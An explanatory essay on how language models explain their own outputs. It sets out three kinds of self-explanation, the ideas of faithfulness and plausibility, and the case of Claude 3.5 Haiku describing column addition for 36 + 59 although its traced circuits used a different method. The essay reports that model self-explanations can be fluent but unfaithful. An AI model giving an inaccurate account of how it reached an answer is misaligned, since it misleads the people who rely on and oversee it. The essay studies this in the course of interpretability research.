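# Three kinds of AI self-explanation: algorithm descriptions, decision-factor attributions and reasoning narratives

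## Three things a model can claim when it explains its answer

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. Chatbots run on such models, and people often want to know where a chatbot's answer came from. If they ask, the model will usually give a fluent reply. A self-explanation is a statement in which a model describes how or why it produced one of its outputs.

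Researchers use the term "self-explanation" for statements with different content. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, used it for cases such as a model that rates a film review as positive and lists "fantastic" and "memorable" as the words responsible. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, also count the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers.

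These statements fall into three kinds, depending on what they assert. An algorithm description gives the procedure the model carried out. A decision-factor attribution gives the inputs that drove the output, and sometimes how much each contributed. A reasoning narrative is a step-by-step rationale leading to the answer. This division is an analytical tool that most papers don't use.

### Where the explanation comes from

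Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, takes the text so far and produces the next token. That token is added to the text and the network runs again, so a reply of two hundred tokens takes about two hundred forward passes.

Later passes reuse results from earlier ones. In each layer, every token has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. To process the newest token, the layer compares its query with the keys of all the tokens so far, which gives a score for each token. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one and uses these to take a weighted average of the values. Past keys and values do not change, so the software stores them in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains.

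In an invented example, a lender gives a model a loan application that lists a monthly income of 3,000, monthly debt payments of 1,500 and a postcode, and the model answers "Declined". If the applicant then asks why, the model's input is the application, the word "Declined" and the question. The model generates each token of its explanation with a further forward pass over that text. An explanation that a model writes after its answer is called post hoc.

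These later passes need not use whatever led to "Declined". A loan officer or a different model could also write a good paragraph of reasons after seeing only the application and the verdict. If someone changed the verdict to "Approved" before the applicant's question, the same model might well give reasons for approving.

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, concludes that such texts are not really explanations. He argues that writing one is just another execution of the model, even if the user asks for the answer and the reasons in a single prompt. He proposes calling the texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they describe. But his argument assumes that the model cannot access information about the prediction process when it writes the explanation. At that point, the KV cache still holds the keys and values that the network computed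 while reading the application, which contain more than the words of the conversation.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested whether a model can detect anything in such stored states. They added a representation of a concept, such as death or programming, to the network's activations while it built the cache for an earlier turn. They kept the words of that turn the same and removed the addition before asking about it. Their main model, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, could detect the addition. The effect was tiny under a plain question and much larger when the prompt included a text on how such detection might work. Earlier internal states can therefore influence later statements, at least when experimenters have planted those states. It is much less clear whether an ordinary explanation of a loan decision draws on earlier states in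 this way. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* points out that genuine introspection and confabulation look alike in conversation, so reading the explanation will not show which one produced it.

### One decision, three claims

When the applicant asks why, the model might give an algorithm description, such as "I divided debts by income and compared the result with a limit". It might instead give a decision-factor attribution, such as "the debts mattered most and the postcode did not matter". Or it might give a reasoning narrative, such as "debts of 1,500 divided by income of 3,000 is 0.5, which is above the limit of 0.4, so the application fails".

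One of these claims can be true while another is false, even though they sound alike. Suppose the network has in effect learned to decline anyone whose debt payments exceed 1,200 a month, whatever they earn. Cutting this applicant's debts to 600 would then reverse the decision, and changing the postcode would not affect it, so the attribution is true. The algorithm description is false, because the network computed no ratio. Both rules decline this application, so it can't show which one the network uses. An applicant with the same debts and an income of 10,000 would show this, because her ratio is 0.15 and only the flat cut-off would decline her.

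An algorithm description can also be true when the claim about decision factors is false. Suppose the network does divide debts by income, but applies a limit of 0.4 in some postcodes and 0.6 in others. The description is then true but incomplete, and "the postcode did not matter" is false, because the same applicant might have got the loan a few streets away.

The written arithmetic is correct, since 1,500 divided by 3,000 is 0.5. To test whether the verdict depended on that calculation, one could change the written 0.5 to 0.2 and let the model continue from there. If it still declines, the calculation probably had no effect on the verdict, though the model may instead have silently recomputed it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the first case as a shortcut from prompt to answer that bypasses the written reasoning. The steps may look plausible, and may even correlate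 with the answer, without being the computation that produced it.

| Kind | Claim | Evidence that bears on it | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm description | The model carried out this procedure | Interventions on internal activations; answers to inputs on which rival procedures disagree | A textbook method in place of the one the network used |
| Decision-factor attribution | These inputs drove the output and those did not | Changes to the inputs, one at a time or together, and their effect on the output | A reasonable-looking factor in place of one that mattered; a true but trivial "what if" |
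| Reasoning narrative | These steps led to the answer | Changes to the written steps, or their removal, and the effect on the answer | Sound steps on which the answer never depended |

The evidence for an algorithm description is probably the hardest to get. Models learn their own strategies during training, and according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), these are inscrutable even to the developers. Researchers therefore intervene inside the network. One method is activation patching, which Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) illustrate in *Position*. The network completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The experimenter then replaces the activations at a chosen layer and token with those from "Rome is the capital of". If the output changes to "Italy", that spot carried the information about which country the city belongs to. Researchers could look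 in the same way for a spot in the loan model that carries the ratio. Studies of this sort have found algorithm descriptions that do not match the mechanism. The usual example is the sum 36 + 59, which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced through Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

Attributions are easier to investigate because they can be tested from outside the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat heat maps over an input text as claims about which parts matter more than others. Such claims can be stress-tested, since erasing the parts said to matter most should change the decision, while erasing those said to matter least should not. A model can also state an attribution as a counterfactual, a change to the input that would have reversed its decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own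 Decision Boundaries* (2025) found a trade-off between counterfactuals that work and counterfactuals that are small. By default, models tended to give trivially valid ones. For example, "I would have approved the loan if you had no debts" is very likely true but tells the applicant almost nothing. A specific threshold, such as "I would have approved it if your debts were 1,150", would be more useful but is much easier to get wrong.

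A reasoning narrative usually implies claims of the other two kinds. The sums in the loan example imply that the model divided and compared. They also suggest that income and debts affected the verdict and that the postcode, which never appears, did not. An experiment can show that the verdict depends on the written steps even when one of these implied claims is false. For example, the network whose limit varies by postcode might rely on both its written 0.5 and its written 0.4, so that altering either would change the verdict. The narrative still does not show that the 0.4 came from the applicant's address.

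### Before or after the answer

The timing of a self-explanation is separate from its kind. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) describes the possible orders of answer and explanation as sampling procedures, where *x* is the input, *y* is the answer, *z* is the explanation, and "~" means "is drawn by the model from".

- Answer first: *y* ~ p(*y* | *x*), then *z* ~ p(*z* | *x*, *y*)
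- Explanation first: *z* ~ p(*z* | *x*), then *y* ~ p(*y* | *x*, *z*)

An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it. If the model writes the explanation *z* first, it can influence the answer *y*, because the model then produces *y* from both *x* and *z*. But the model may still reach its verdict from the application *x* alone, as if it had written no steps.

Any of the three kinds of explanation can come before or after the answer, although people tend to associate narratives with the explanation-first order and attributions with the answer-first order. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) is about deciding whether two records describe the same thing. One of its prompts calls for a yes-or-no answer together with a table that scores how much each field contributed. A prompt could also call for the scores first. A model can also write out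 its arithmetic after giving the answer.

An algorithm description that comes before the answer is somewhat special because it amounts to a plan. If the model writes that it will divide debts by income and then does so in writing, the procedure takes place at least partly in the text, over many forward passes, where a reader can follow it. The reader still can't see the computation inside each pass, and the plan does not describe how the pass that wrote "0.5" arrived at that number.

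### Other names for similar lines

Several authors divide the field similarly under different names. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) separate input attributions, mechanistic accounts of circuits and representations, and natural-language rationales. These correspond roughly to decision-factor attributions, algorithm descriptions and reasoning narratives. Hong and Roth then compare how much attributions and rationales help an observer predict a model's other answers. But the attributions in their comparison come from an outside method that perturbs the input and records how the output changes, so they are not self-explanations, even after a template has turned them into sentences.

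Sun sorts explanations by form: highlighted parts of the input, free-text explanations, and chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning before an answer). Tests for one form are not easy to apply to another. For example, an evaluator can delete a highlighted word from the input and see whether the prediction changes, but cannot do this with a free-text explanation because it was never part of the input. An explanation's form also does not reliably show its content, since free text may describe a procedure, list factors, or do both in one sentence.

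Pres and colleagues classify explanations by whether the model describes its internal mechanisms, its behaviour, its uncertainty, or the effect of training on its weights. Within each category, they distinguish explanations of why two similar inputs led to different outputs from descriptions of what many cases have in common. Their table has no row for chain-of-thought reasoning, and they discuss its faithfulness as a separate case study.

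### Faithfulness, plausibility and completeness

Much of this work relies on Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions of faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They concede that the first definition leaves open what a model's reasoning process is and how to compare two of them. When testing a self-explanation, it helps to specify the claim being tested. "The loan explanation is faithful" could mean that the network computed a ratio, that the debts drove the verdict, or that the verdict depended on the written sums, and evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

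They also want faithfulness to be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the model's process and loses information, so anyone who looks for an input where the two diverge can expect to find one. It is more useful to know for which models, tasks or regions of the input space an explanation is accurate enough to rely on. The ratio description might hold for nearly all salaried applicants but fail for those who report no income, because their ratio can't be computed.

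Plausibility is a poor guide to whether any of these claims is true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights never reflect what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend keeping human ratings out of faithfulness tests, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation.

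Some evidence suggests that faithfulness and agreement with humans can diverge in practice. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models for edits to an input that would change their own decisions, and counted an edit as faithful if the decision did change. Prompting the models to work from a rationale produced smaller edits that agreed better with the evidence humans pick out but were less faithful. But larger models did better than smaller ones on both measures, so improving one does not always make the other worse.

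Faithfulness also differs from factual accuracy. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model can give a wrong answer and faithfully explain how it reached it. *NeuroFaith* (2025) uses questions that require an intermediate fact, such as what the capital is of the country where a certain tower stands. One possible outcome it lists is a correct answer with an explanation that names the wrong intermediate fact, even though the right one is detectable in the circuit, the set of internal components that carries out the computation.

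Completeness is the share of an output's causes that the explanation mentions. No readable explanation will be very complete. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the written narrative as lossy compression, because the computation is spread across the network and prose can include only part of it. They object to tests that treat an omission as proof of unfaithfulness.

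The loan example suggests where their objection is strongest. If the model writes "the debts mattered most" and leaves out income, which also counted for something, the attribution is incomplete but may still be true. Writing "the postcode did not matter" when the postcode set the limit is false, and the need to compress an explanation doesn't excuse it. The written sums are harder to classify because they never mention the postcode. Many readers will take the omission to mean that the postcode didn't matter, though the text never states this. Researchers disagree about whether to score such a narrative as incomplete or as unfaithful.

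## Algorithm descriptions and the test case of 36 + 59

Addition is a convenient test case for algorithm descriptions because everyone agrees on the right answers, there are several ways to reach them, and most people explain a sum by describing the column method they learned at school. A model that gives the same description may have used a different method.

### Why correct answers cannot settle the question

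In the loan example, an applicant with a high income could reveal which rule the network used, because the two rules gave different results for her. Correct procedures for addition always give the same answer, so the answer can't reveal which one was used. The column method adds the ones, carries a 1 if they reach ten, and then adds the tens. Someone could instead turn 36 + 59 into 36 + 60 and subtract 1, or look the sum up in a table of all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. All three methods give 95. *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* (2025) also treats the school rule for carrying as one of several possible ways to carry in any base above 2.

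Suppose a model gets all 10,000 sums right and reports that it carried a 1 whenever the ones digits added up to ten or more. Its answers don't favor this report over a claim that it looked up the sums in a table, because both procedures would give the same answers.

Mistakes are more useful, because different procedures tend to go wrong in different ways. Someone who adds in columns and forgets to carry will get 85 for 36 + 59, but will still get 32 + 45 right, because that sum has no carry. Someone who works out the last digit exactly and estimates the rest could be off by ten on either sum, and might give 67 or 87 for 32 + 45. Mistakes on sums without a carry would be some evidence against the column method. But a model that is good at two-digit addition makes few mistakes to study.

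The remaining option is to look at the network's intermediate states. Researchers often do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some quantity from the activations. In *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), probes detected the carries in three-digit sums with nearly perfect accuracy by layer 19. This shows that the information was present, but the network may not have used it.

Interventions can test whether a network uses a variable, though they can also mislead. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, looked for the carry by swapping activations between sums that had one and sums that didn't. It seemed to find the carry in the middle layers, but the swap had probably moved the tens digit of the answer instead. The carry and that digit matched perfectly in those sums, and the effect disappeared in a test that separated them. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would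 Falsify It?*, warns against inferring one kind of finding from another in this way. A network can represent a variable at a spot where a change alters the output, yet not use that variable to produce the output.

### How researchers build an attribution graph

Lindsey and colleagues compared a procedure stated by Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, with a mechanism inside the model. Using the method from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), they built a more readable stand-in for parts of the network, used it to form a hypothesis about how the model reached an output, and tested that hypothesis in the original model.

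The network's attention layers use queries, keys and values to move information between tokens. It also has multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which use many neurons to process the information at each token. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains little. The researchers therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using units called features instead of neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as a particular word or a range of numbers. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

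Let *x*(*l*) be the transcoder's input activations at layer *l*, *a*(*l*) the strengths of its features there, and *ŷ*(*l*) its reconstruction of the MLP's output. *E* and *D* are learned matrices.

- Features: *a*(*l*) = JumpReLU(*E*(*l*) *x*(*l*))
- Reconstruction: *ŷ*(*l*) = *D*(1→*l*) *a*(1) + *D*(2→*l*) *a*(2) + … + *D*(*l*→*l*) *a*(*l*)

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The sum in the second line lets a feature in an early layer contribute directly to every later MLP output, which is why the transcoder is called cross-layer. Training minimizes the squared difference between *ŷ* and the real output, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

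The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs. It is an imperfect copy, with a normalised reconstruction error of about 22% in the largest version for Haiku. To study one prompt, the researchers add the missing part back as "error nodes", which they can't interpret, and reuse the original model's attention patterns. The result gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee the same mechanism. Two procedures for addition can likewise give the same answers through different steps.

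The researchers draw an attribution graph from this adjusted model. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. An arrow from a source *s* to a target feature *t* has the weight *A* = *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ, where *a*ₛ is the activation of the source and *w*ₛₜ is the strength of the connection. The weights of the arrows into a feature add up to its value before the threshold, so each weight is the contribution of one source. The full graph is far too large to read, so the researchers prune it. This typically removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about a fifth. The researchers then group similar features by hand and label each group.

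In the final step, the researchers return to the original model and inhibit a group of features, often by setting them to the negative of their original values. They then check whether the other groups and the output change as the graph predicts. They chose the labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust either to fit the results.

### Two pathways to 95

Features are much easier to label than usual for addition, because the researchers could run every prompt of the form "calc: a+b=", with both numbers from 0 to 99, and plot where each feature was active. A feature that responds to sums of a certain size appears as a diagonal band, and one that responds to particular last digits appears as a regular grid. The plots completely describe when a feature is active for these problems.

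For 36 + 59, one pathway in the graph works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 lead to a feature for that combination, which leads to "the sum ends in 5". Another pathway estimates the size of the sum. Features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to "the sum is near 92". Ameisen and colleagues further divide this estimate into a low-precision path and a moderate-precision path. The pathways run in parallel and merge near the end.

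The combination of 6 and 9 works like an entry in an addition table, so the researchers call such features lookup table features. There is a mathematical reason why the network needs this intermediate step. Before the threshold, a feature's value is a sum of a part that depends on one number, a part that depends on the other, and a constant. Write this as *f*(*x*, *y*) = *g*(*x*) + *h*(*y*) + *c*. It follows that

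*f*(1, 4) + *f*(2, 3) = *f*(1, 3) + *f*(2, 4).

A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Each number contributes separately to the feature's input, so the inputs for these two pairs add up to the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two inputs are above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be too, and the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No single feature can therefore detect a sum in general directly from the two numbers. The network can get around this by detecting particular combinations and then grouping those with the same sum.

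Neither pathway alone gives the answer. "Ends in 5" fits 85, 95 and 105, and "near 92" fits a range of numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that the estimate allows 88 to 97. Ten consecutive whole numbers contain each last digit exactly once, so 95 is the only one that ends in 5. A wider range, such as 84 to 98, would leave both 85 and 95.

The real features are less clear-cut. Some make the model more likely to output numbers of roughly the right size, others make it more likely to output numbers ending in 5, and both kinds make 95 more likely. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in Llama-3.1-8B, where parallel computations are each ambiguous but together determine the answer.

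The estimate has to use more than the tens digits, because a number in the thirties plus a number in the fifties can be anything from 80 to 98, which includes both 85 and 95. In the column method, the carry determines which is correct. The size pathway in the graph can also distinguish them because it represents the numbers as near 36 and near 60, which approximately reflects their ones digits.

The interventions mostly fitted this picture. When the researchers inhibited the ones-digit features for either number, the last-digit pathway weakened while the "near 92" features stayed mostly intact. Inhibiting the approximate features for the two numbers did the reverse. When the researchers inhibited the features for the 6, the model confidently answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and ends in the last digit of 9 + 9. But inhibiting the features for the 9 produced 91, not the 92 expected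 by the same logic, and Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into these exact numbers.

The answer 98 is also weaker evidence against carrying than it may seem, because the column method gives 98 for 39 + 59, which also involves a carry. A sharper test would replace the lookup feature with one for a pair that needs no carry, such as numbers ending in 2 and 1, and leave the size pathway unchanged. A network that used columns would then lose the carry and answer 83, while one that used the two pathways should answer 93.

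Lindsey and colleagues found further evidence that the lookup feature is a real part of the model's arithmetic. The feature was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations, where no sum is written out. One citation was to volume 36 of a journal whose numbering counts from 1959, so the volume was published in 1995. Replacing the "6 plus 9" features with "9 plus 9" features changed the model's prediction from 1995 to 1998.

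### The model's own account, clause by clause

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the sum in an ordinary question and told it to answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked it to explain briefly how it got this, it described the column method.

| What the model claimed | What the graph contains | Assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It added the ones: 6 + 9 = 15 | A lookup feature for 6 and 9 that leads to "ends in 5" | Partly right |
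| It carried the 1 | No feature that the researchers identify as a carry | Unsupported and probably false |
| It then added the tens: 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | An approximate sum of the two whole numbers, computed in parallel | Probably false |
| The result was 95 | The output 95 | True |

The claim about the ones is partly accurate, since the network does combine the 6 and the 9. Lindsey and colleagues compare this to how many people memorize the one-digit addition table. But the column method needs both digits of 15, because the 5 goes into the answer and the 1 is carried to the tens column. The pathway in the graph leads to "ends in 5", and the researchers report no use of the 1.

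Nothing in their account corresponds to the carry. Someone who says they "carried the 1" normally means that the ones column produced something that the tens column then used. The network seems to use the estimate to get the tens digit right. The estimate does help to choose 95 over 85, as a carry would, but if that were enough to count as carrying, the model's description would be almost impossible to get wrong, because any correct procedure has to choose 95 over 85 somehow.

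This part of the verdict is uncertain because the method could have missed a carry. The graphs don't show why the network attends to what it does, and the researchers held the attention patterns fixed during their interventions, so neither would reveal a carry that worked by changing those patterns. A carry could also be in the error nodes. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) gives some reason to take the possibility of a missed carry seriously, since it suggests that other models process carry information separately from their circuits for individual digits.

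The transcoder might also make a sequence of steps look shorter than it is, since its features can skip layers. Ameisen and colleagues found a case where the graph therefore omits a chain of "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other. It might likewise omit a process that first adds the ones and then passes on a carry. However, the ones-digit interventions took place in the original model and left the estimate mostly intact, which is hard to explain if the tens digit depends on the ones column.

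The evidence supports the claim about the tens less well than the claim about the ones. The researchers found features that combine approximate sizes, and they describe no step that adds 3, 5 and 1. Some features in their addition graphs respond to sums that start with a 9, but these represent a property of the result, which the network could reach either by carrying the 1 or by estimating. The model's word "then" also implies an order that the parallel pathways don't have. The model's explanation omits the estimate and substitutes a different procedure.

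Lindsey and colleagues checked whether the model used the column method in conversation, even though it had used a different procedure for the bare prompt "calc: 36+59=". They made a graph for the conversation, tracing back from the "95", and found the same input, lookup and sum features as before. The model had also been told to answer in one word, so it could not work through the columns in writing first.

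That graph shows how the model arrived at 95, but not why it later wrote that it had carried the 1, because the researchers did not trace the words of the explanation. They compared the model's explanation with its calculation without finding out how the model produced the explanation.

The explanation is mathematically correct and would work well for teaching addition or checking the answer, but it doesn't accurately describe what the model did. People often ask "how did you get that?" when they want a justification, so a model might reasonably respond by showing how the sum works. However, the reply was in the first person and the past tense, so most readers would take it as a report of what the model did.

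### Why the explanation and the calculation might differ

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition by different processes. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training data. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights until it gave the right answers, which produced circuits that nobody designed. Anthropic also says that people's written explanations gave the model no hints about how to do arithmetic "in its head".

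Training rewards the model for predicting 95 after "36+59=", whichever procedure it uses. When a text asks how someone got 95, training rewards the model for predicting what a person would write next, and people usually write about carrying. Neither case directly rewards the model for giving an explanation that matches its own circuit. The explanation could match if the column method were the easiest circuit to learn, but that would be a coincidence.

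This account seems plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, and Anthropic says only that the mismatch "may reflect" this difference in learning. Researchers could test it by inhibiting the estimate or the lookup feature while the model answers, then removing the inhibition and asking for an explanation. If the model always described the column method, whichever feature they had inhibited, that would suggest the description comes from general knowledge of how people add. If the description changed to fit the altered calculation, even when the answer stayed the same, that would be evidence against the imitation account.

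Lindsey and colleagues say the model has no "metacognitive" insight into this capability. That goes a little further than the evidence, which is that the model did not report its procedure when they asked it a brief, open question. It might have done better with a more specific question, such as whether it had estimated the size of the sum, or with training in how to describe its own activations. A correct answer to such a question would need a separate check, since a model could have read about this experiment.

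### How much one example can support

The example shows that a model can answer correctly and give a fluent, mathematically valid description of a procedure while apparently having used a different one. A right answer and a good explanation are therefore not enough to safely infer which procedure the model used. The example doesn't show how often such mismatches occur, even for addition in the same model, and it is hard to generalise from Claude 3.5 Haiku to the much more capable models of 2026.

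There is also much more evidence about how the model adds than about how it explains its addition. The researchers examined the addition features across 10,000 sums, found the same structure in a smaller, 18-layer model, and intervened on the pathways. Ameisen and colleagues also note broad agreement with earlier studies that found parallel heuristics for size and remainders. The evidence about the self-explanation comes from one question about one sum. I would be much less surprised if the finding about the self-explanation failed to generalise than if the finding about addition did.

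Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published cases from these successes and call them a biased sample. The addition result could still be right, but the collection isn't representative of how the model works. Sums may also be unusually easy to trace, because researchers can list every input and know the correct answer to each.

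Even here, the researchers mistook a "6 plus 9" feature for one that detected any sum ending in 5 when they relied only on examples of text. They corrected the mistake using plots of all 10,000 sums. No such complete plot exists for a feature related to, say, refusing a request.

The interventions are a fairly coarse check. The researchers usually changed several features at once and tried different ranges of layers, then used the range with the largest effect. Ameisen and colleagues also compared how the replacement model and the original respond to the same disturbance. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The evidence is therefore stronger for the broad division into last digit and size than for any detailed account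 of how one feature affects another.

Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended the tracing method, and Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, hosts their work. Such work can increase confidence in attribution graphs, but even with a better graph of addition, researchers would still need a larger set of self-explanations to compare with it.

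### Later tests

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 directly compare a model's description of its procedure with the mechanism that produced its answer. The effort required may be one reason. Anthropic estimated that understanding the circuits for a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human effort, and a proper study would need many prompts, several models and different ways of asking.

The closest work tests something slightly different. *NeuroFaith* checks the intermediate fact a model names against the model's internal representations, but a model could name the right fact and still be wrong about how it used that fact. Eftekharizadeh looks inside models while they explain their answers, but the target is a misleading hint in the prompt, so the work tests a decision-factor attribution.

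*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains models to describe their internal representations and mechanisms, and examines whether a model can learn to explain itself better than another model can explain it. This training is a promising way to get more accurate algorithm descriptions, but its success would not show that a chatbot that hasn't had it describes its mental arithmetic accurately.

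*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) studies how language models carry when adding. It gives models partly completed four-digit sums with the working written out, and changes the incoming carry while keeping the rest of the arithmetic fixed. It also examines, at different stages of training, the model's internal states just before it writes a carry or a result. In these sums the carry is already in the text, where later steps can use it, whereas with 36 + 59 the model wrote about a carry only after it had given the answer.

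## Which algorithm description counts as correct

Researchers could compare Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of how it added 36 and 59 with an attribution graph. Other groups have studied addition in other models with other methods, and they describe it differently. If a model's description fits one group's account and contradicts another's, it isn't obvious whether the description should count as correct.

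### Three accounts of the same skill

Three of these accounts are fairly easy to compare because each covers an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 or 3.1, Meta's open-weight models.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large set of simple memorised rules that each push the output slightly towards the right answer. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They patched activations between pairs of problems, such as "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =", to find the parts of the network that mattered. About 200 neurons in each middle or late MLP layer, roughly 1.5% of the layer, were enough to produce correct answers.

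They then plotted when each of these neurons was active. One fired for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and made the model more likely to output a number in that range. Others responded to features of a single number, such as whether it was even. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. The model still got most of them right because several rules support each answer.

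*Modular Arithmetic* describes separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds. Its main models were Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B. The researchers looked for neurons whose activity distinguished between the digit pairs in one column, then swapped those neurons' activations between two sums. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. Replacing the units neurons' activations in the first sum with those from the second should change the model's answer from 578 to 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

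Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a geometric method. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. On their account, the network represents each number by its position on a straight line and on four dials, which have 2, 5, 10 and 100 hours. If *C* is a fitted matrix, the activation for a number *a* is approximately

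*h*(*a*) = *C* × [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100].

A line combined with a dial makes a helix. To add two numbers, the network in effect turns the dials. On the ten-hour dial, 36 is at 6 and 59 is at 9, and moving 9 hours forward from 6 ends at 5. On the hundred-hour dial, 36 is at 129.6 degrees and 59 is at 212.4 degrees. These add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95, which gives the correct tens digit without carrying a 1. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm, after earlier work on much smaller networks.

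To test the helix, they gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation with the fitted helix for the correct number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21. Substituting the correct number's real activation raised it by 8.34, and substituting a general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions as the helix raised it by 6.13. They also found that, roughly, attention heads first copy the two numbers' helices to the last token, then MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. They could not isolate the calculation that builds the sum's helix, but they suspect that the network uses identities such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*.

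### Where the accounts conflict

Part of the disagreement is only about level of detail. Suppose a neuron reads the ten-hour dial and fires when the sum is at 5. Anyone who plots its activity will find the heuristic "the result ends in 5", and both descriptions are true. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons as waves with the same periods as the dials, and the modelled inputs gave about 75% of the performance of the real ones.

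Heuristics may also be parts of digit circuits. In a small check, *Modular Arithmetic* found a neuron for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds circuit and one for even results in the units circuit. But the neuron for results between 150 and 180 fits this explanation less well, since that range depends on both the hundreds and the tens.

*Addition in Four Movements* is coarser than any of these accounts. It proposes that the structure of the problem becomes readable first, then carries and sums, then the digits of the result, and finally the output. The accounts based on heuristics, digit circuits and dials could all fit that order.

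Other differences are harder to reconcile. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules, whereas the Clock is one operation that works for every pair of numbers. To decide between them, researchers would need to know how the network gets from the helices for two numbers to the helix for their sum, a step Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. That step might be a large set of memorised combinations.

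The Clock and the digit circuits are conflicting descriptions of how the model computes the tens digit. The Clock's hundred-hour dial uses the whole of both numbers, so it needs no carry, whereas independent digit circuits do. *Modular Arithmetic* reports that replacing the units activations in 347 + 231 with those from 347 + 415 made 572 much more likely, but had a far smaller effect on 582, the answer with the carry. The units circuit therefore seems not to pass on the carry.

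These conflicts affect how to judge a self-explanation. Suppose Llama 3 8B described the column method for 36 + 59, and that the findings on three-digit sums also apply to two-digit ones.

| Claim | If heuristics are right | If digit circuits are right | If the Clock is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I added 6 and 9" | Partly true at best, since some neurons respond to the result's remainder | True, in the units circuit | Partly true, since the ten-hour dial combines them but gives only the 5 |
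| "I carried the 1" | False | Possibly true, somewhere outside the digit circuits | False |
| "I added 3, 5 and 1" | False | Partly true, since the tens circuit combines 3 and 5 | False, since the hundred-hour dial uses the whole numbers |

Each account might also describe only part of what happens. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that models use different kinds of mechanism in parallel, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock could be one of several methods. If so, a description that names only one method would be incomplete.

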